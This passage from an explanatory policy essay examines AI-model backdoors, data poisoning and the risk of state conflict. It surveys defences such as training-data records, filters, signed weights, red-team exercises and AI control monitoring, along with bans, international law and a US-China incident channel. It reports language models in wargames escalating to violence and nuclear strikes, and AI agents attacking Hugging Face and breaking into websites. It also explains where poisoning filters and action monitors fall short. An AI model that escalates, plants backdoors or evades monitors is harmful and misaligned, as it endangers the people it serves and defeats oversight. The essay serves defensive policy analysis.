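Schneider told the Texas National Security Review that the evidence most supports deliberate escalation. On this view, the main danger is that a leader will start a war because a secret weapon seems to make victory easy, rather than that both sides will stumble into one.

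### Would AI sabotage be different?

Much of this evidence should apply to AI. Planting a backdoor takes time and access, its effects are uncertain, and the saboteur may lose a valuable source of intelligence if it is exposed. These are all reasons for governments to hold back. A state that discovered a backdoor might also doubt its own weapons, as the players with a vulnerability did, and avoid a fight.

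But Borghard and Lonergan's argument relies partly on cyber weapons expiring quickly. They quote Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, who said in 2019 that such capabilities rarely lasted six months. Defenders can sometimes fix a software flaw within minutes. A backdoor in a model's weights may fade with further training, but it could last for years if a military keeps using the same model, so it might still be there in a crisis.

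Even after finding the backdoor, the developer may be unable to remove it with confidence, and withdrawing the model could take weeks. That would put the two states in the middle row of Gartzke and Lindsay's table, where the saboteur has a short time to extract concessions and the victim may feel pressure to act first. It would also weaken the cyber commitment problem, since the saboteur could reveal the implant without losing all of its advantage.

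A backdoor might also cause more visible harm. Borghard and Lonergan expect restraint largely because most cyberattacks don't hurt anyone. If a backdoor made a drone fire on its owner's troops, the public might care far more about the deaths than about how they were caused.

The restraint in the wargame also came from players who knew about their vulnerability. The victim of an undiscovered backdoor doesn't know about it and so has no reason to be careful. Only the saboteur knows, so the situation is most like that of the exploit-only group, which used nuclear weapons most often. In the bargaining example, a settlement became impossible once the saboteur believed that its implant had more than a two-thirds chance of working. A real backdoor might be far less likely to work, but the saboteur can't fully test it on the rival's systems, and the wargame's players readily trusted a weapon they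 had never tried.

Most of the evidence for restraint comes from people, but governments may increasingly ask AI models for advice. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them, in rare cases, chose violence or even nuclear strikes. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. The 2024 experiment is weak evidence about real crises because another model invented the consequences of each decision. But it gives no reason to assume that an AI adviser, even one that nobody had tampered with, would hesitate as the human players did.

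## What could keep the danger in check?

Better security inside AI companies would do the most to prevent backdoors, because it hinders tampering no matter who attempts it. Bans on foreign models block only one way of introducing them, and international law is vague about a backdoor that nobody has triggered. Preventing an unwanted conflict depends more on agreements between governments. The United States and China announced some in late 2026 but have published few details.

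### Records, filters and signatures

Banerjee and Aarne want AI companies to keep much better records of their training data. A company would store the web address and date of every page it collected, note which model had written any AI-generated text, and log every later change. If a backdoor were discovered, these records would help the company trace its source and work out which other models were trained on the same material, though they wouldn't stop a spy from publishing poisoned pages.

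Filters are supposed to keep poisoned text out, and they would have to be extraordinarily accurate. Suppose that 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and that a filter catches 99.9% of them. The attacker then has to get

250 ÷ 0.001 = 250,000

documents into the company's raw data. At its estimated rate, the Pravda network publishes that many articles in less than four weeks. A stricter filter would catch more poison, but it would also throw away more good data and make the model worse. Some poison gets past even a well-informed filter. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples although it had a description of exactly how the attack worked.

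Comparing a model's weights with a signed copy can expose a swap, but only after training ends. During training the weights change constantly, so there is no approved copy to compare them with. The company could save a copy at every step, but a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Saving 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes, not counting the data and other records an investigator would want. Banerjee and Aarne would like training to be exactly repeatable, so that auditors could rerun it and compare the results, but this needs more research.

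### Insiders, mock attacks and shared warnings

The usual defence against a disloyal employee is to require several people to approve any change to a dataset or the release of a model. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing the work on filters between teams, so that no one outside a small group understands the whole system. They accept that this would slow the work and might make the filters worse. Executives are harder to guard against because they can often override security rules and find a business reason for unusual access, so an insider-threat programme that exempts the chief executive leaves a serious gap.

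To find such gaps, Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organise regular mock attacks (red-team exercises). Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems. Private security firms would separately try to plant backdoors, using test copies of the training systems because an attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars. The programme would start with one or two volunteers and might become compulsory in its third year for companies with large federal contracts. The precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American military networks and infrastructure. The weaknesses it exposed led to the creation of the organisation that became US Cyber Command.

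Mock attacks would test a company's defences against intruders better than its defences against poisoned web pages. Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure how to test the defences against poisoning, because later training might remove the poison's effect, and if it didn't, the company might have to restart the whole training run.

| Measure | What it mainly prevents or limits | Main cost or gap | Position when Banerjee and Aarne wrote |
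|---|---|---|---|
| Data records and filters | Poisoned training data | Filters discard good data and miss disguised poison | Filters in use, but underdeveloped |
| Signed weights | Swapped or altered models | Little help during training | Feasible for finished models |
| Insider-threat programmes | Tampering by staff | Slower work | In need of strengthening |
| Government red-team exercises | Unnoticed gaps in security | Costly test systems | Proposed |
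| Information sharing with government | Repeated use of one attack against several companies | Competition law and trade secrets | Companies share with each other, without the government |

The last row refers to an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The White House's AI Action Plan called for a government-led centre to share warnings about AI security, mainly with operators of critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne want the centre to include the companies that build the models. They also want a legal exemption, because competitors that share information about data poisoning might otherwise break competition law.

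One proposal is for the standards agency NIST to write voluntary security standards at three levels. The lowest would protect against about ten skilled attackers with a budget of up to $1 million, and the highest against a thousand people working for several years with up to $1 billion. The lowest would come first. The highest, which covers the most determined state operations, would come last because it depends on technology that doesn't exist yet.

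CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that American companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways. They are mainly a response to misbehaving AI agents, and an auditor could check them without looking for foreign tampering.

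### Using a model that might be compromised

A government can also limit the damage a backdoor could do if triggered. This approach, called AI control, assumes that any model might act against its owner. The owner restricts the model to narrow tasks, isolates it from other systems, records what it does and blocks suspicious actions. For example, a coding agent without internet access can't send passwords to an attacker, even if no one has found its backdoor.

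AI control has the great advantage that it doesn't depend on finding a backdoor before the model is used, but Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least developed of the defences they discuss. It also makes AI agents slower and less independent, which reduces their usefulness. It works best against actions that a monitor can recognise, such as an unauthorised upload, and would have much more difficulty blocking an intelligence summary that slightly underrates an enemy.

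### Bans and home-grown models

A procurement ban keeps a rival's exported models out of government offices. It addresses the route over which the attacker has the most control, and governments lose little by it if good domestic models are available. But it does nothing about poisoned web pages, recruited engineers or hacked suppliers. Even if Washington banned every Chinese model, Chinese intelligence could use these other routes to corrupt an American model that the government uses.

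A ban can also miss a foreign model inside a domestic product. The American order against DeepSeek covers other companies' tools built on its technology, but an agency can't remove a tool if it doesn't know what is in it. Suppose that an agency buys 40 software products and that each has a 5% chance of containing a banned model that the seller hasn't declared. The chance that at least one does is

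1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

Governments could require sellers to name every model a product is built on, including any whose answers they used as training data. This would be much cheaper than scanning every model, but it depends on sellers knowing this information and reporting it honestly.

Some governments want "sovereign" models, which their own country builds and controls. These remove the need to trust a foreign supplier, but they cost a lot, may be less capable, and still learn from public text that a foreign state can poison. A country that saves money by starting from a foreign open-weight model may inherit whatever is hidden in it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest the cheaper protection of buying models from several developers and having the models check each other's work. This fails if the models share a backdoor, for example because they all came from the same base model.

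If rival states exclude each other's AI models, both could become more suspicious. A ban without published evidence looks like an accusation, and if fewer foreign engineers use a country's models, fewer can say from experience that a rumour about those models is false. Exclusion also removes one reason for restraint, since a state would hesitate to corrupt a rival's model that its own companies used. However, a government that uses none of its rival's models can't blame them when something breaks.

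Recent events suggest that exclusion and diplomacy can go together. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips days before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The two leaders still promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But such promises are little evidence of what either country's intelligence agencies suspect.

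### What the law forbids

No treaty deals specifically with backdoors in AI models, so lawyers have to apply older rules. One is the rule against intervention. Under the test that the International Court of Justice set out in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it forbids a state to coerce another over matters that the other may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Corrupting a model that a government used to run an election might violate this rule, but corrupting one to steal commercial secrets probably would not.

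Secrecy makes it hard to establish that a backdoor is coercive. On a narrow view, a state coerces another by pressing it to change its behaviour, and a victim that doesn't know about a backdoor feels no pressure. Britain's attorney general took a broader view in 2022, saying that coercion could include depriving a state of control over matters it is entitled to decide for itself. A hidden backdoor could qualify under that definition.

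The United Nations Charter bans the use of force. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study by international lawyers, assesses whether a cyber operation counts as force by comparing its scale and effects with those of ordinary force. A backdoor that crashed an aircraft would almost certainly break the ban, while one that had never been triggered almost certainly would not. Lawyers disagree about cases in between, such as tampering that shuts down a banking system without physically damaging anything.

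A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and most states set a higher threshold for an armed attack than for a use of force. Finding a dormant backdoor would therefore rarely justify a missile strike. MAIM's threat of sabotage faces a similar difficulty, because building a powerful computer program is not an armed attack under current law. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war and that norms will adapt. The law may change in that direction.

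The law of armed conflict allows ruses such as camouflage and decoys. A backdoor that makes drones ignore tanks with a certain marking looks like a lawful ruse. Using a red cross as the marking would be unlawful, because armies may not disguise tanks with a protected emblem.

The law also protects civilians. An army may not target them or launch an attack likely to harm them out of proportion to the military advantage. A state that made enemy drones fire on a crowd would be responsible even though the drones belonged to someone else. It is less clear who would be responsible if the backdoor only made a drone skip a marked tank, and the drone then hit a civilian lorry. Lawyers also have not agreed whether corrupting a model counts as an "attack" if it causes no physical damage, or how to judge a backdoor that a state planted in peacetime and triggered during a war.

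### A promise to leave some systems alone

Governments could agree to keep backdoors out of nuclear command systems and out of safety mechanisms, such as the monitors and off-switches that keep an AI under control. Each side would give up an option that some of its military planners might value, but it would reduce the risk that the other side would launch its missiles in a panic or lose control of a dangerous AI. Either outcome could also harm the side that planted the backdoor, so each would have a reason to keep the agreement even when nobody was checking.

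There is a weak precedent in the voluntary norms for computer security that a United Nations group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed on in 2015. Under one norm, states should try to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions in technology products. The norm has no enforcement, and it didn't end suspicion about such functions.

The promises the United States and China have made about military AI concern who makes decisions, not sabotage. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a November 2024 agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, describes it more narrowly as an agreement that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Under the narrower version, AI could still supply the warnings a president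 acts on, and a backdoor could corrupt those warnings.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a wider understanding between Trump and Xi that there should be no major military operation "without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. This matters for backdoors because a person who approves each target has a chance to notice that the software keeps missing certain vehicles.

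Verifying any promise not to plant backdoors would be very hard. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with verifying a nuclear treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI models, and the methods for reading a model's internal workings don't yet give results that all experts would accept.

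A promise not to sabotage would also be hard to verify. Each government could search its own systems for backdoors without having to inspect the other's territory, but finding none would not prove that the promise had been kept. If it did find one, it might not be able to prove who had planted it. General-purpose models make the promise harder to keep because, to be safe, it would have to cover any model that the rival might later adapt for its nuclear systems.

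Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal AI arms control and suggest confidence-building measures instead, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The main such measure so far is a channel for AI incidents, though its history is discouraging. People who attended talks in Switzerland in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that when American officials raised the danger of runaway AI, the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. Interest in the channel revived in 2026 after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities.

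In September 2026, the United States and China announced plans for a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange planned for November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which use different names for the technology but agree on the substance.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include sharing methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said it should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. A week later, the public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump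 touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when they would apply. By early December there was no clear public sign that the channel had begun to operate.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for such a channel to work, each country would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree which incidents to report to each other and probably assign technical staff to the work. Triolo thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason for an alert.

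The attack on Hugging Face shows why domestic reporting has to come first. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing, however good the channel between them, until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week later.

The channel would be most useful when an accident looked like sabotage. Take the earlier example of a warning system that fails during a confrontation, after which officials put the chance of sabotage at 71%. A simple denial from the rival shouldn't change their minds, because a guilty government would deny it too. But suppose that the rival supplies technical records that an innocent government could produce 80% of the time and a guilty one could fake 20% of the time. The chance of sabotage then falls to

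(0.71 × 0.2) ÷ (0.71 × 0.2 + 0.29 × 0.8) ≈ 38%.

That might be enough to delay a dangerous decision. But the records would probably contain secrets, and Triolo thinks whether the channel survived tense periods would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information. A state that had planted a backdoor could also use the channel to mislead its victim.

### Staying open to attack

Security inside AI companies conflicts with MAIM, because the threat of sabotage deters a project only if sabotage has a good chance of working. If every American company adopted all of Banerjee and Aarne's proposals, Chinese intelligence would find it harder to plant a backdoor, but also harder to stop a project it thought endangered China.

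Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should avoid only hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. In the longer run, they want inspections to supplement spying and sabotage, so that deterrence depends less on poor security. They argue that the alternative is a secretive and heavily protected race that would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation".

This leaves room for ordinary precautions, but the limit is undefined. Signing a model's weights would hardly look like preparation for war, but moving a data centre into a mountain might. One possible compromise is to protect models thoroughly against hidden tampering while leaving the buildings and power supplies exposed. Each side could then trust its own models, knowing that the other could still shut them down.

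The compromise has a serious drawback. If good security ruled out covert sabotage, one of the milder stages of pressure in MAIM, a frightened government might have to start with something more violent. Controls that stop a spy from altering a model would often also keep him from seeing how advanced it is. A government that knew less about its rival's progress might attack a project that was no threat.

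A company also can't leave its systems open to only one foreign government. A weakness that lets Chinese intelligence slow down an American project could let a terrorist group or a disgruntled engineer corrupt the same model. Inspections could reduce the need for such weaknesses, but inspectors would first need to be able to tell what a model can do and whether anyone has tampered with it.
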